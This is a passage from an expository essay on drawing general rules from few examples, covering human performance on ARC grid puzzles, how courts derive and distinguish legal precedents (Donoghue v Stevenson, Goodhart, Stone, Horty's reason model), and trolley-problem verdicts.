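Experiments that prompt students to explain provide better evidence. Kiran Bisra and colleagues combined 64 reports of such experiments in 2018 and found an average gain of 0.55 standard deviations. Yet Barbieri's meta-analysis found smaller gains from worked examples in studies that added prompts to explain than in studies that didn't. The two results are compatible, since Bisra's meta-analysis covers many kinds of study material and Barbieri's compares different studies with one another. But together they suggest that telling students to explain an example doesn't reliably make them learn more from it.

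Explaining an example can rule out its accidental features even when there is no second example to compare, as when the stacking learner's proof showed that the colour of the box didn't matter. But a student with a mistaken idea of force could explain every step fluently and still keep the wrong features.

### Grid puzzles and shared mistakes

In the tumour experiments, people had to notice that an earlier example was relevant. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles designed to test artificial intelligence, removes that difficulty by showing the examples next to the problem. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the solver must infer the rule and draw the output for a new input. One rule is to turn every connected group of fewer than three same-coloured tiles green.

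In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) selected 75 of these puzzles, each with two to six examples, and called the set CogARC. They tested 40 people under supervision and then a larger group online, and analysed results from 220 of the online group. With up to three attempts at each puzzle, the supervised group solved 89.5 per cent and the online group 80.1 per cent.

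These figures overstate what people learned from the examples alone, because solvers whose first answer failed also learned that it was wrong. On the first attempt, the online group's success rate ranged from 12.3 per cent on the hardest puzzle to 98.4 per cent on the easiest, with a median of 73.9 per cent. In an earlier study called H-ARC, which used ARC's training puzzles, the average success rate was 59.9 per cent on the first attempt and 76.2 per cent after three.

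People did worse when the rule combined more ideas, but the size of the grid and the number of colours made no significant difference. They also did not improve with practice. As the session went on, they started drawing sooner, but their accuracy fell slightly, perhaps from tiredness.

Many of the wrong answers were identical. Ahn and colleagues counted a wrong answer as common if at least five people submitted exactly the same grid on their first attempt, and some puzzles had a high proportion of these. In one puzzle, solvers had to add a red segment to complete a rotating pattern. Fifty-four people submitted the correct grid, but more submitted one of the three most common wrong grids.

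Random slips would rarely produce this much agreement. Even a three-by-three grid with ten colours can be filled in a billion ways, although most people begin by copying the input, which leaves far fewer likely answers. Ahn and colleagues suggest that the examples in such puzzles supported a different generalisation from the intended one, and that shared biases lead people to it. Such generalisations would be ordinary rivals in the terms used earlier. But the finished grid doesn't show which rule the solver had in mind, so some people may instead have found the right rule and overlooked the same tile.

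Shared biases probably help to explain the successes too. People wrote the ARC puzzles using ideas that come readily to other people, such as objects, counting and symmetry, and Ahn and colleagues picked their 75 by hand. A solver who prefers rules that another person would think of is more likely to find the intended rule in a puzzle like that. It's much less clear that this preference would help with examples that no person designed, such as a few measurements of an unfamiliar material.

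## What principle does a single court decision establish?

In England, the United States and other common-law countries, much of the law comes from past decisions instead of statutes, and lower courts must follow even a single decision of a higher court. Lawyers there therefore routinely draw a rule from one worked example. But the judge was settling one dispute and may not have thought about any other, unlike the designer of a grid puzzle, who has one rule in mind and chooses every example to fit it.

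### Ratio and dicta

A precedent is a past decision on a disputed point of law that has authority in later cases. Most decisions aren't precedents, because the parties agree about the law and dispute only what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* divides a typical judgment into the facts, the legal question, the reasoning, the ruling on that question, and the result.

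The ratio decidendi (Latin for "reason for deciding") is the proposition of law that a decision establishes, and later courts must follow it. A judge's other remarks about the law are obiter dicta ("things said by the way"), which may persuade later courts but don't bind them. Suppose the judge in the stolen-coat case rules that the hotel must pay, and adds that a railway would have to pay for a suitcase stolen from its left-luggage office. The remark about railways is a dictum, because the judge could have reached the same result without it.

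Judges rarely state their own ratio, and when they do, later courts don't have to accept the wording. *Ratio Decidendi and Rules of Law* gives four reasons for not just taking the rule the judge states: the judge may not state one, the stated rule may be too wide, it may be too narrow, or the judges in an appeal may each state a different rule. Lücke's *Ratio Decidendi* (1989) gives examples. In *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), the whole judgment was one sentence saying the defendants had won, and lawyers have debated for generations what effect it has as a precedent. In 1867 a judge held a bank liable for an employee's fraud, and his rule covered frauds committed in the course of the job "and for his master's benefit". In 1912 the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, dropped the requirement of benefit to the employer and held an employer liable for an employee who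 had cheated a client for his own gain.

In *Precedent in English Law*, the Supreme Court judge Leggatt (2024) traces this freedom to a distinction Sir Matthew Hale drew in the seventeenth century. The exact words of a statute are the law because Parliament enacted them. The common law is "unwritten", even though reports of it fill libraries, because no particular wording of it is authoritative.

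### The snail in the ginger beer

In August 1928 May Donoghue went to a café in Paisley, near Glasgow, with a friend. Her printed case for the appeal, the Scottish Law Reports' *Appellant's Case*, states that the friend bought her ginger beer in a bottle made of dark opaque glass. Donoghue drank some, and when her friend poured out the rest, a decomposed snail came out too. Donoghue claimed that the drink had made her ill.

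Donoghue had not bought the ginger beer herself, so she had no contract with anyone, and she sued the manufacturer, David Stevenson, for carelessness. At that time, people injured by a carelessly made product usually couldn't sue the manufacturer without a contract. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords decided by three to two that she could (The Spectator, 1932). The Lords ruled only on whether she would have a claim if her story was true. One of the parties died before a trial could test it, so, as Lücke notes, nobody ever established that there was a snail in the bottle.

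The table lists nine facts of the case, as Donoghue alleged them, and describes each at four levels of generality.

| Fact | As it happened | Wider | Wider still | Widest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of harm | a decomposed snail | a dead animal | any foreign matter | any dangerous fault |
| Article | ginger beer | any drink | anything people consume | any article that can injure |
| Inspection | dark glass hid the snail | the container hid the fault | nobody could have seen the fault | nobody was likely to check |
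| Defendant | a maker of fizzy drinks | a maker of food or drink | any manufacturer | anyone who makes or repairs things |
| Fault | carelessly let in a snail | bottled drinks carelessly | made goods carelessly | acted carelessly |
| Claimant | a Scottish shop assistant | a Scottish woman | any woman | any person |
| Link to the article | a friend bought it for her | someone bought it for her | she used it | it was likely to affect her |
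| Harm | a stomach illness | any illness | any bodily injury | any loss, including money |
| Time and place | Paisley, 1928 | Scotland, 1928 | Scotland, at any time | anywhere, at any time |

How broadly we describe a fact can decide a later case. In the next table, we vary only how we describe the article, and describe the other eight facts broadly enough not to matter. "Yes" means that the injured person can sue the manufacturer for carelessness, and "no" means that the old law still applies.

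| Manufacturers who must take care | Mouse in a bottle of lemonade | Glass in a loaf | Irritant chemical in underwear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of ginger beer | no | no | no |
| Makers of any drink | yes | no | no |
| Makers of anything people consume | yes | yes | no |
| Makers of any article that can injure | yes | yes | yes |

Donoghue has a claim under all four rules, so they are rivals in the sense used earlier. The underwear case soon arose in *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills* (1936), after a doctor in Adelaide developed a severe skin disease from woollen underwear that still contained chemicals from the factory. The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, held the manufacturer liable and so rejected the first three rules.

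Later courts extended the principle along other rows of the table. In 1939 an English judge held a repairer liable to a pedestrian who was struck by part of a badly repaired lorry wheel, although she had never used the lorry. In 1941 the Court of Appeal held engineers liable to a man injured in a lift they had repaired carelessly. Courts were less willing to extend the principle to other kinds of harm. In 1977 the House of Lords allowed a claim against a local council over the cost of defective foundations, but in 1990 overruled that decision.

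After *Donoghue*, courts still held manufacturers liable only for carelessness. Morrison (1992), in *Towards a Computational Model of a Theory of Legal Reasoning*, recounts a 1938 case in which a couple fell ill after drinking lemonade contaminated with carbolic acid. The publican who sold it had to pay because the law of sale required the goods to be of proper quality, but the manufacturer did not, because the judge accepted that it had taken reasonable care. Someone who summarised *Donoghue* as "manufacturers pay for contaminated drinks" would have got this case wrong, even though it also involved a contaminated bottled drink.

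### Goodhart's material facts

In 1930 the legal scholar Arthur Goodhart proposed a method for finding the ratio of any case. He thought it a mistake to look for the rule that the judge had announced, and looked instead at how the judge had treated the facts:

1. List the facts as the judge accepted them, whether or not they are true.
2. Remove the facts that the judge treated as immaterial, either openly or by implication. The date, for example, is immaterial unless the judge says otherwise.
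3. Combine the remaining facts with the decision. Together they are the ratio.

Goodhart wrote, "It is by his choice of the material facts that the judge creates law." One of his examples was *Hambrook v Stokes* (1925), in which a woman died of shock after seeing a road accident that threatened her child. Her husband won damages from the person who had carelessly caused the accident. The case is authority for a similar claim by a bystander's family only if the judges treated the fact that the woman was the child's mother as immaterial.

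The method explains how *Raffles v Wichelhaus* can be a precedent even though the judges gave no reasons, because the report still contains facts and a result. It also greatly reduces the number of possible combinations of facts, since only one would remain if a judge clearly sorted all nine facts about the snail into material and immaterial.

But sorting the facts doesn't determine how broadly to describe them. In 1957 J. L. Montrose pointed out that "the facts of the case" could mean this particular snail in this particular bottle, or the classes to which they belong. A rule for future cases has to refer to classes, and the snail belongs to many. If a judge treats it as material that Stevenson made ginger beer, we still don't know whether the rule covers only ginger beer, all drinks or all manufactured goods. Goodhart replied to his critics in 1959, but according to Lücke he ignored this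 point.

### Stone's count

Julius Stone, a legal philosopher in Sydney, took up Montrose's point the same year. He showed in detail that if a case has several facts, each of which can be described at several levels of generality, a great many rules fit the decision.

The nine facts in the table show how quickly the number grows. First suppose that a rule must either mention a fact as it happened or leave it out. Each fact then has two possibilities, and excluding the rule that leaves out everything gives

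2⁹ − 1 = 511

rules. If a rule can also describe each fact at any of the four levels, each fact has five possibilities, counting omission, and the number becomes

5⁹ − 1 = 1,953,124

This count includes some rules more than once. Requiring the claimant to be "any person" is the same as not mentioning her, and requiring the events to happen "anywhere, at any time" is the same as not mentioning place or time. Counting each rule once gives 4² × 5⁷ − 1, or 1,249,999 rules. All of them fit *Donoghue v Stevenson*, and any two would give different results in some imaginable case.

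A further decision can eliminate many of these candidate rules. If a claimant wins even though one of the nine facts is missing, every rule that requires that fact is wrong, which eliminates 256 of the original 511. But a court can't choose its examples as a teacher would. It has to wait for a case that helps distinguish between the remaining rules, brought by an injured person who can afford to sue.

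Stone concluded that judges who apply a precedent have "leeways of choice", and that there is no one ratio to find in a single case. Jeremy Bentham had mocked precedent for leaving judges free to follow it only when they liked it, but Stone welcomed this freedom as a way for the law to adapt. He also separated two questions that lawyers treat as one. *The Dynamic Model of the Judicial Process* (1964) explains that his "descriptive" ratio is the reasoning by which the earlier court reached its decision, and his "prescriptive" ratio is the reasoning that a later court must follow. On this view, even a perfect record of the judges' thoughts in 1932 wouldn't settle how the judges of 1936 had to decide the underwear case.

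### What narrows the choice

Stone's argument is correct if a later court has only the facts and the result. But the court usually also has many pages of reasoning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes tends to support one level of generality over another. Lord Atkin, one of the three judges in Donoghue's favour, relied on the fact that a manufacturer sends out goods meant to reach the consumer unchanged, with no reasonable chance for anyone to examine them on the way. That reason doesn't depend on the snail, the ginger beer or Scotland, so it applies equally to a tin of salmon. It applies less well to a machine that the buyer's engineers will test before using.

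But the reasons can be more or less general. Lord Atkin also wrote, more broadly, that people must take reasonable care not to injure their "neighbours", meaning anyone they should foresee their actions could closely affect. This would cover careless drivers and builders as well as manufacturers. His judgment therefore contains both a narrow and a wide principle, and the court needed only the narrow one to decide the case. Lord Buckmaster, who dissented, thought the duty couldn't be limited. He argued that a duty on makers of food would have to cover every article, and he saw no reason why it shouldn't then apply to houses.

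Lawyers' shared training excludes most of the other combinations. No competent lawyer would argue that the decision protects only Scottish shop assistants, since the law of negligence exists partly to compensate people for careless injury, and the claimant's job has no bearing on that. In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), the American scholar Karl Llewellyn included the legal conditioning of judges among fourteen "steadying factors" that make appeal courts more predictable. If this training settles how to treat seven of the nine facts, and lawyers disagree only about which of the four levels to use for the article and for the harm, then 4 × 4 = 16 rules remain out of more than a million.

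This is an inductive bias, and it is probably the main reason precedent works as well as it does. Agreement among lawyers also matters more than agreement among solvers of a grid puzzle, because later court decisions help make one reading of a precedent the right one. But people are likely to dispute the remaining 16 rules. The five judges who heard *Donoghue* were all experienced lawyers, and they still divided three to two.

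Lücke gives a different answer to Stone. He argues that a ratio binds only in cases at least as strong as the precedent, and that extending it further needs a separate justification. If a bystander's family had won in the first case, a mother's family would have to win in the next, because her claim is stronger, but a win for the mother's family wouldn't settle the bystander's case. This identifies a core of cases that a precedent clearly settles, and formal models of precedent make the idea exact. But to say that the mother's claim is stronger, a judge must already know that a close family tie counts in a claimant's favour. The facts don't establish that, so Lücke's answer also depends on the reasons for the decision, or on views that lawyers already share.

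Another reply is that the cases that reach court are unrepresentative, because people with clear cases usually settle. Neither side wants to pay lawyers to reach a result that both can predict. The economists George Priest and Benjamin Klein developed this argument in 1984. Suppose that products injure 1,000 people a year, and that all 16 remaining rules give the same answer in 960 of their cases. If those 960 settle and the other 40 go to court, every reported case will be one in which the precedent left the answer open. A student who reads only the law reports could conclude that precedents never determine the answer, although in this example they do so in 96 per cent of disputes.

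The same method of reading precedents scores very well on the earlier measure of reliability when D is the mix of all disputes, and badly when D is the mix of appeals. Stone could accept this, since he was mainly interested in what appeal judges do. This result is a better reply to people who think his argument makes the law as a whole unpredictable.

### Edict or example

These arguments depend partly on what a precedent is taken to be. Leggatt contrasts two views, using labels he heard from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. On the view of "precedent as edict", judges make rules much as legislators do, so later courts look at what they said to find the rule they intended. In 1957 one English judge held that only the judge who decides a case can determine which of his remarks belong to the ratio. On the view of "precedent as example", later judges look at what the court did and seek the principle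 that best justifies that decision along with others, which the first judge may not have thought of.

Both views have a problem. If a precedent is an edict, its wording should bind, but lawyers generally accept that it doesn't. Leggatt complains that barristers increasingly treat snippets of judgments as if they came from statutes. A later court that treats a precedent as only an example has to choose among the principles that fit it, as Stone pointed out. Leggatt thinks lawyers use both approaches without noticing the tension, though he leans towards treating precedents as examples.

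Leggatt illustrates the lack of a fixed wording with *Rylands v Fletcher*, in which water escaped from a reservoir and flooded a neighbour's mine. The courts held the reservoir's owner liable even though he had not been careless. Lawyers call this "the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*", but they still argue about which activities it covers, whether the use of the land must be abnormal, whether the defendant must own the land, whether the claimant must be a neighbouring landowner, and which kinds of injury count. Leggatt points out that these arguments are not simply about what the judges' original statement of the rule means.

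The two judges lawyers quote most often on the reservoir case stated its rule differently. In 1866 Mr Justice Blackburn applied it to anything likely to do mischief if it escaped. When the House of Lords upheld the decision in 1868, Lord Cairns referred to a "non-natural" use of land, which many later judges treated as an extra condition. In 2003 the House of Lords refused to apply the rule to water that had leaked from a pipe supplying a block of flats. By then the High Court of Australia had abolished it as a separate rule and left such claims mostly to the law of negligence, which grew out of *Donoghue*. Judges have mostly narrowed the principle of the reservoir case and widened that of the snail case, and nobody could have predicted this from the facts and results of the two cases alone.

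## How far does a precedent bind later courts?

Judges can narrow a principle by distinguishing the case that established it, without overruling that case. The later court accepts that the new facts fall within the earlier ratio but points to a difference between the cases that justifies a different result. Even a trial judge can distinguish a decision of the highest court in this way.

Suppose that a trustee looks after a painting for a child and wrongly gives it to a friend, who has no idea that it belongs to a trust. The child sues the friend and wins. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of this example, the ratio has three factors: the defendant received trust property, the transfer was a breach of trust, and the defendant did not pay. In a later case, all three are present again, but the recipient has used the gift as security for a loan and would lose heavily by returning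 it. The later court can let her keep it, as long as its ruling respects two formal limits:

- The ruling must keep every factor in the earlier ratio. The court can add a fourth factor, such as reliance on the gift, but it can't drop or replace any of the first three.
- The ruling must still support the earlier result. The court can't make an exception for everyone who received the property in good faith, because the friend did too and would then have won.

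In version-space terms, the later court may replace the earlier rule with a narrower one that still fits the worked example. These limits are so loose that a court could confine the ruling to paintings, or to gifts made on a Tuesday. Leggatt describes how Lord Denning came close to this in 1959, when he disagreed with an earlier House of Lords decision about a paint shop. Denning said it might bind the Lords "if there is another such paint shop anywhere", but not for anything else. If judges could always do that, a precedent would settle almost nothing beyond its own facts. Whether they can depends on what a precedent fixes.

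### Rule, principle or balance of reasons

Joseph Raz, Larry Alexander and Frederick Schauer share a view of precedent as edict. On this view, the painting case lays down a rule for everyone who receives trust property without paying. This explains why lawyers search for a ratio, and why a court may have to follow a decision it thinks mistaken. But it makes distinguishing look odd, because a rule is meant to treat a class of cases alike despite their differences, and distinguishing lets a judge use one of those differences to escape the rule. It is also unclear why a lower court should have the power to amend a higher court's rule. And lawyers don't usually think that the law changes when a court distinguishes a case, because they think the exception already existed.

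Raz replies that courts do have a limited power to amend earlier rules, and that the two formal limits define it. The power would be less peculiar if later courts could make only the changes that the earlier court would have made. Schauer suggests a presumption against distinguishing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that judges don't consistently observe either restriction. *Reasoning by Precedent* (Stevens 2018) reports that Alexander and his co-author Emily Sherwin would abolish distinguishing, and that they consider this a small loss because they think the alternatives can't explain how precedents constrain anyone. Their position is consistent, but it doesn't describe what common-law courts do. Under it, either the first judge would have to foresee every exception from a single case, or later courts would have to apply a rule they can see is wrong.

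Ronald Dworkin ties a precedent to the principles that justify it. Perhaps the child won because people shouldn't lose their property to someone who gave nothing for it because a trustee was dishonest. On this approach, a judge can distinguish the precedent whenever its justification doesn't extend to the new facts. But judges also distinguish precedents whose justification does extend to the new facts, because something else outweighs it. If the property has become security for a loan, the child's claim is as good as before, but the recipient has more to lose.

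A defender of this approach can answer that the binding principles are those that best justify the whole body of decisions, including decisions that protect people who rely on what they receive. The idea is old; Leggatt quotes Lord Mansfield's remark of 1774 that precedents "serve to illustrate principles". But on this view, the painting case is one of thousands that support the principle, so it is misleading to say that anyone draws the principle from it alone.

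The approach also gives the ratio little role. Courts must follow or distinguish a precedent only when the new facts fall within its ratio. Otherwise, the precedent is at most an analogy, which they are free to reject. If the underlying principle were binding, analogies would be binding too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* says that Dworkin's remarks on "strict" precedent are sensitive to the role of the ratio. It adds that if a justification does not settle how abstract the ratio is, the court's own wording may have to.

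Grant Lamond proposed in 2005 that a precedent is a decision about the balance of reasons in one setting. The court in the painting case decided that the child's reasons outweighed everything on the friend's side, and later courts must treat that as correct. The ratio lists the reasons that were enough to win. A judge who distinguishes the case asks whether the new facts change the balance. This explains why the friend's good faith can't justify an exception, since the first court already weighed it and found it insufficient. McBride (2018), in *No Reasons*, argues that Lamond misdescribes Raz's account in important ways, so the two accounts may be closer than Lamond suggests.

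Lamond's view faces a difficulty when a judge thinks the child should have lost. If the reasons never favoured the child, any difference might seem enough to justify departing from the decision, such as the trustee giving away a house instead of a painting. Lamond can reply that the judge must ask whether the difference makes the case against the child stronger than it was on the earlier facts. Giving away a house instead of a painting doesn't, so the judge must follow the precedent. Alexander doubts that judges can generally make such comparisons. Some comparisons will be difficult, but a judge can often see that a difference is irrelevant without agreeing with the original decision.

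### Horty's model

The philosopher John Horty has turned Lamond's proposal into a precise model, which he develops at book length in *The Logic of Precedent* (2025). The model describes a case by its factors, which are facts that favour one side or the other. The definitions used here come from *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026).

A precedent consists of a set of factors X, an outcome, and the reason R that the court gave, which is some or all of the factors in X that favour the winner. Suppose the claimant won. Let U be any set of factors for the defendant, and V any set of factors for the claimant. The precedent establishes that V outweighs U, written U < V, if

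U ⊆ X and R ⊆ V

The court's reason, alone or with further factors on the same side, outweighs any factors that favored the defendant in that case. A later court may make any decision that doesn't contradict the rankings already established. A decision contradicts them if it would mean that one set of factors both outweighs another and is outweighed by it.

The coat stolen from the hotel shows how this works. Suppose that two factors favoured the coat's owner and two favoured the hotel:

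- p1: the hotel took charge of the coat.
- p2: the owner was staying at the hotel.
- d1: a notice disclaimed responsibility for losses.
- d2: the hotel charged nothing for the cloakroom.

The court found for the owner because of p1, so p1 outweighs d1 and d2 together, and each of them separately.

Now a customer sues a restaurant over a stolen umbrella. The restaurant took charge of the umbrella (p1) and left its cloakroom unattended (p3), but it displayed a notice disclaiming responsibility (d1). The notice is the only factor on the restaurant's side, so a decision for the restaurant would rank d1 above p1. The coat case already ranks p1 above d1, so the court must find for the customer.

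In another case, a restaurant took charge of a hat (p1) and displayed the same notice (d1), but the hat's owner left the cloakroom ticket on a table and a thief used it to collect the hat (d3). The court may find for the restaurant because of d3, since no earlier court has weighed an abandoned ticket against p1. Or it may find for the owner because of p1, which would rank p1 above d1 and d3 together. But it can't find for the restaurant because of the notice alone. Either decision adds a ranking that will constrain later courts.

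Suppose instead that the report of the coat case gives the facts and the outcome but no reason. Horty's model of such precedents makes precise Lücke's idea that a precedent binds only in cases at least as strong. The coat case binds a later court only if the new case contains every factor that favoured the coat's owner and no factor favouring the defendant that was absent from the coat case. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats a precedent without a stated reason as a special kind, in which the reason includes all the winner's factors. The umbrella case lacks p2, so the court can now decide it either way.

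| New case | Factors | If the court's reason is known | If only the outcome is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel guest's suitcase | p1, p2, d1 | owner must win | owner must win |
| Restaurant customer's umbrella | p1, p3, d1 | owner must win | open |
| Hat collected with an abandoned ticket | p1, d1, d3 | open | open |

Knowing the reason for the decision in the coat case, and not just the outcome, doubles the number of possible cases it settles. With three possible factors on each side, there are 7 × 7 = 49 combinations in which each side has at least one factor. If we know the reason, the coat case settles the 12 in which p1 is present, with or without p2 and p3, and the defendant has d1, d2 or both, but not d3. If we know only the outcome, it settles the six of these that include p2.

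So stating the reason doubles the number of cases that this one example settles. In all six additional cases, the owner wasn't staying with the business, a situation the first court didn't face. The facts and outcome of the coat case can't show that p2 was unnecessary, so later courts have to rely on the judge's statement that it was. If the judge was wrong about p2, stating the reason also extends the mistake to more cases.

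Stating a reason helps less when there are many factors. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) considers 2²⁶, or about 67 million, possible case descriptions. It finds that a later court can too easily escape a precedent known only by its outcome, and that reasons help "to some extent, but far from completely". Suppose there are 13 possible factors favouring each side, and a claimant with four beats a defendant with three. The outcome alone settles 2⁹ × 2³ = 4,096 descriptions. If the court gave one of the claimant's factors as its reason, the precedent settles 2¹² × 2³ = 32,768, which is eight times as many but still only one in 2,048 of all descriptions.

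Dividing the dispute into separate issues helps far more. In the scheme that *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* examines, no issue depends directly on more than five things, so at most 2⁵ = 32 precedents are enough to settle it. Fewer than 150 precedents would settle every issue, even without stated reasons. But the division into issues and the model's factors are both background knowledge that lawyers bring to the cases. Before anyone can apply the model, someone has to list the factors, decide which side each one favours, and choose how generally to describe them. Stevens points out that Horty and others who use such models set these difficulties of interpretation aside.

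Actual precedents can also conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example about trade secrets in which the claimant won one case and the defendant won another that was stronger for the claimant. A third case should then go to the claimant under the first decision and to the defendant under the second. The factors don't determine which decision to follow, so lawyers have to look at something else, such as which court was higher.

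### When a later court rewrites the reason

The restaurant's lawyer in the umbrella case could also argue that the coat case was really about hotel guests, so the ratio of the coat case should be that a business must pay if it takes charge of someone's things and that person is staying there. This narrower rule keeps the earlier factor, adds another that was present in the coat case, and still supports the earlier result. It therefore satisfies both formal limits on distinguishing, yet it lets the restaurant avoid a decision that is binding under Horty's model.

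Horty considers this a form of overruling rather than distinguishing, because a court that rewrites the reason in the coat case removes the ranking of p1 above d1. A court that rules for the restaurant in the hat case because of the abandoned ticket leaves every earlier ranking in place and adds a new one. This distinction also qualifies the result in his earlier paper, *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, where he proved that a model of precedent based on narrowing rules is equivalent to one based on ranking reasons. The two models allow the same decisions when courts narrow a rule by making exceptions for considerations on the other side, but not when courts can add any fact of the earlier case to its ratio.

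Mullins calls the restaurant's move restrictive reinterpretation and argues that appeal courts undeniably make it. Under a former English doctrine, employers weren't liable when one employee injured another. Before the doctrine was abolished, the House of Lords avoided it by reading earlier precedents as covering only employees engaged in the same activity. Mullins proves that if courts could rewrite every reason in this way, the model with stated reasons would allow the same decisions as the model with outcomes alone, so the six additional cases that the coat decision settled would all be open again.

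One response is to count the absence of a factor as a factor for the other side. The restaurant could then distinguish the coat case in the ordinary way, because its customer was not a hotel guest. Sometimes this makes sense. If an airline has to carry a leashed assistance dog, the absence of a leash is a reason to refuse another dog. But Mullins points out that it doesn't always work. Bribing a competitor's employee counts against someone accused of stealing trade secrets, but not having bribed anyone hardly counts in their favour.

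Mullins thinks other decisions offer better protection. Suppose another court has held a theatre liable for a stolen scarf, again despite a notice and because the theatre had taken charge of the scarf. The scarf's owner had a ticket for the play but was not an overnight guest. A ratio limited to overnight guests no longer fits both decisions. The restaurant's lawyer would have to argue that the coat's owner won because he was a guest and the scarf's owner because she had a ticket, although both courts gave the same reason. Mullins thinks a court could still formally accept this argument, but that doing so would look opportunistic.

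### Narrow rulings and unrepresentative cases

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *One Case at a Time* (1999) that judges should often decide no more than they need to. Rulings of this kind, which he called minimalist, are narrow because they settle few other cases, and shallow because they avoid deep theory. Sunstein also defended incompletely theorised agreements, in which people accept a result, and perhaps a modest principle, without agreeing on what ultimately justifies it. In the coat case, two judges could both rule for the owner because of p1 while disagreeing about what justifies p1. One might think that businesses should pay because they can insure more cheaply than their customers, and the other that anyone who takes charge of a coat implicitly promises to look after it.

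In Horty's model, a shallow ruling causes little difficulty, because later courts can apply the ranking of p1 over d1 and d2 without knowing which judge had the better theory. A narrow ruling causes more. A court that relies on p1 and p2 together settles half as many cases as one that relies on p1 alone, and later litigants must pay to find out how the rest will be decided. Sunstein accepted that wider rulings can be better when people need to plan.

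His argument for narrowness is strongest when the judge has reason to doubt that the facts are typical. In "Do Cases Make Bad Law?" (2006), Schauer questioned the traditional view that having a real dispute to decide helps judges make better law. A vivid case can dominate a judge's thinking and seem representative of the cases the new rule will govern, even if it is very unusual. Suppose that cloakrooms lose 1,000 items a year, 100 of them through an attendant's carelessness, and that businesses ought to pay only for those 100. If the one case that reaches the court involves an attendant asleep at the counter, a rule that businesses must pay for every loss will give the right result in that case and the wrong one for 900 losses a year.

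The guarantees of PAC learning assume that examples come from the same source as new cases, but a judge deciding a lawsuit can't be sure of that. Studying the sleeping attendant more closely won't show the judge how many attendants stay awake. Legislatures don't necessarily do better. Jeffrey Rachlinski replied in 2006 that courts and legislatures each have weaknesses, because a legislature thinking about broad classes can miss what a concrete case would bring to its attention.

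Distinguishing partly protects against Schauer's problem. If a later case has a new factor that favors the business, such as an abandoned ticket, the court is free to reconsider. If the later case only lacks a factor that helped the first claimant, such as a sleeping attendant, the court may be bound. A judge who suspects that the attendant's carelessness mattered should therefore include it in the stated reason. The ruling will then settle fewer cases, but it won't oblige later courts to make careful businesses pay.

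### One decision or a settled line

Some legal systems avoid relying on a single example. Officially, French courts apply the law and don't make it, so a judgment has to rest on legislation and not on an earlier decision. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that five short articles of the civil code have acquired a vast body of case law on civil wrongs, which lawyers regularly cite in court. French lawyers use the term *jurisprudence constante* for a settled line of decisions, which carries far more weight than any single decision. Louisiana, whose law has French and Spanish roots, has a similar doctrine. In *Doerr v Mobil Oil* (2000), its supreme court explained that one decision is enough for precedent in the common-law sense, whereas *jurisprudence constante* needs a series of agreeing decisions.

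Precedent once bound English judges less strictly. In the seventeenth century, Hale wrote that decisions have great weight, especially when they agree with earlier ones. In 1672 Chief Justice Vaughan held that a judge shouldn't follow a decision he believes to be mistaken, since that would be "to wrong every man having a like cause, because another was wrong'd before". Leggatt traces the stricter modern doctrine to the nineteenth century, when Parliament reorganised the courts into a clear hierarchy and Bentham and John Austin persuaded many lawyers that judges make rules. In 1898 the House of Lords confirmed that even its own earlier decisions bound it, a rule it kept until 1966.

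A line of decisions has two advantages over a single one. Later decisions, like the scarf case, can lack incidental features of the first and so rule out narrow readings of it. They can also reveal mistakes, if the question has a right answer that doesn't depend on what the courts decide. If each court independently has an 80 per cent chance of choosing the right one of two answers, five courts that all agree are wrong about once in a thousand times.

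That calculation assumes that the courts decide independently. If the first decision binds the other four courts, their agreement shows only that they obeyed it, and the chance of a mistake is still one in five. A strict doctrine of precedent gives litigants a settled answer after one case, but makes later agreement much weaker evidence that the answer is right. Agreement among French courts should in principle be stronger evidence, because each is officially free to disagree. In practice, a lower court that departs from the settled view of the Cour de cassation, the highest civil court, risks having its judgment quashed, so French courts aren't fully independent either.

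## Can moral principles be drawn from judgments about a few cases?

Moral philosophers also reason from cases, but they have no equivalent of the Cour de cassation to settle which reading is right. Much of their recent debate starts from the two tram cases mentioned earlier. In Switch, a bystander can divert a runaway tram from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Footbridge, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a man off a bridge into the tram's path. When Marc Hauser and colleagues put versions of these cases to several thousand people online in 2007, 85 per cent thought it permissible to divert the tram and 12 per cent to push the man.

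At least three principles fit both majority verdicts:

- The means principle: do not use a person's death as a means of saving others. The bystander in Switch would be glad to find the side track empty, but the plan in Footbridge needs the man's body.
- The redirection principle: you may redirect an existing threat towards fewer people, but you may not create a new one.
- The force principle: do not kill anyone with the force of your own muscles.

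Two more cases separate them. In Loop, which the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson introduced in 1985, the side track curves back to rejoin the main track. The trolley would reach the five from the other side if the one person's body didn't stop it. In Trapdoor, the man on the footbridge stands on a hatch, and the bystander can drop him onto the track by pulling a distant lever.

| Principle | Switch | Footbridge | Loop | Trapdoor |
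|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means | permits | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| Redirection | permits | forbids | permits | forbids |
| Force | permits | forbids | permits | permits |

If one of the three principles is right, correct verdicts on Loop and Trapdoor would show which. People's actual verdicts are less helpful. In Hauser's study, 56 per cent thought it permissible to divert the trolley in Loop. Matthew Liao and colleagues reported in 2012 that people are more willing to divert it after considering Switch than after considering Footbridge. Joshua Greene and colleagues found in 2009 that 63 per cent of people approved of dropping the man in Trapdoor, while 31 per cent of those given the ordinary footbridge case approved of pushing him.

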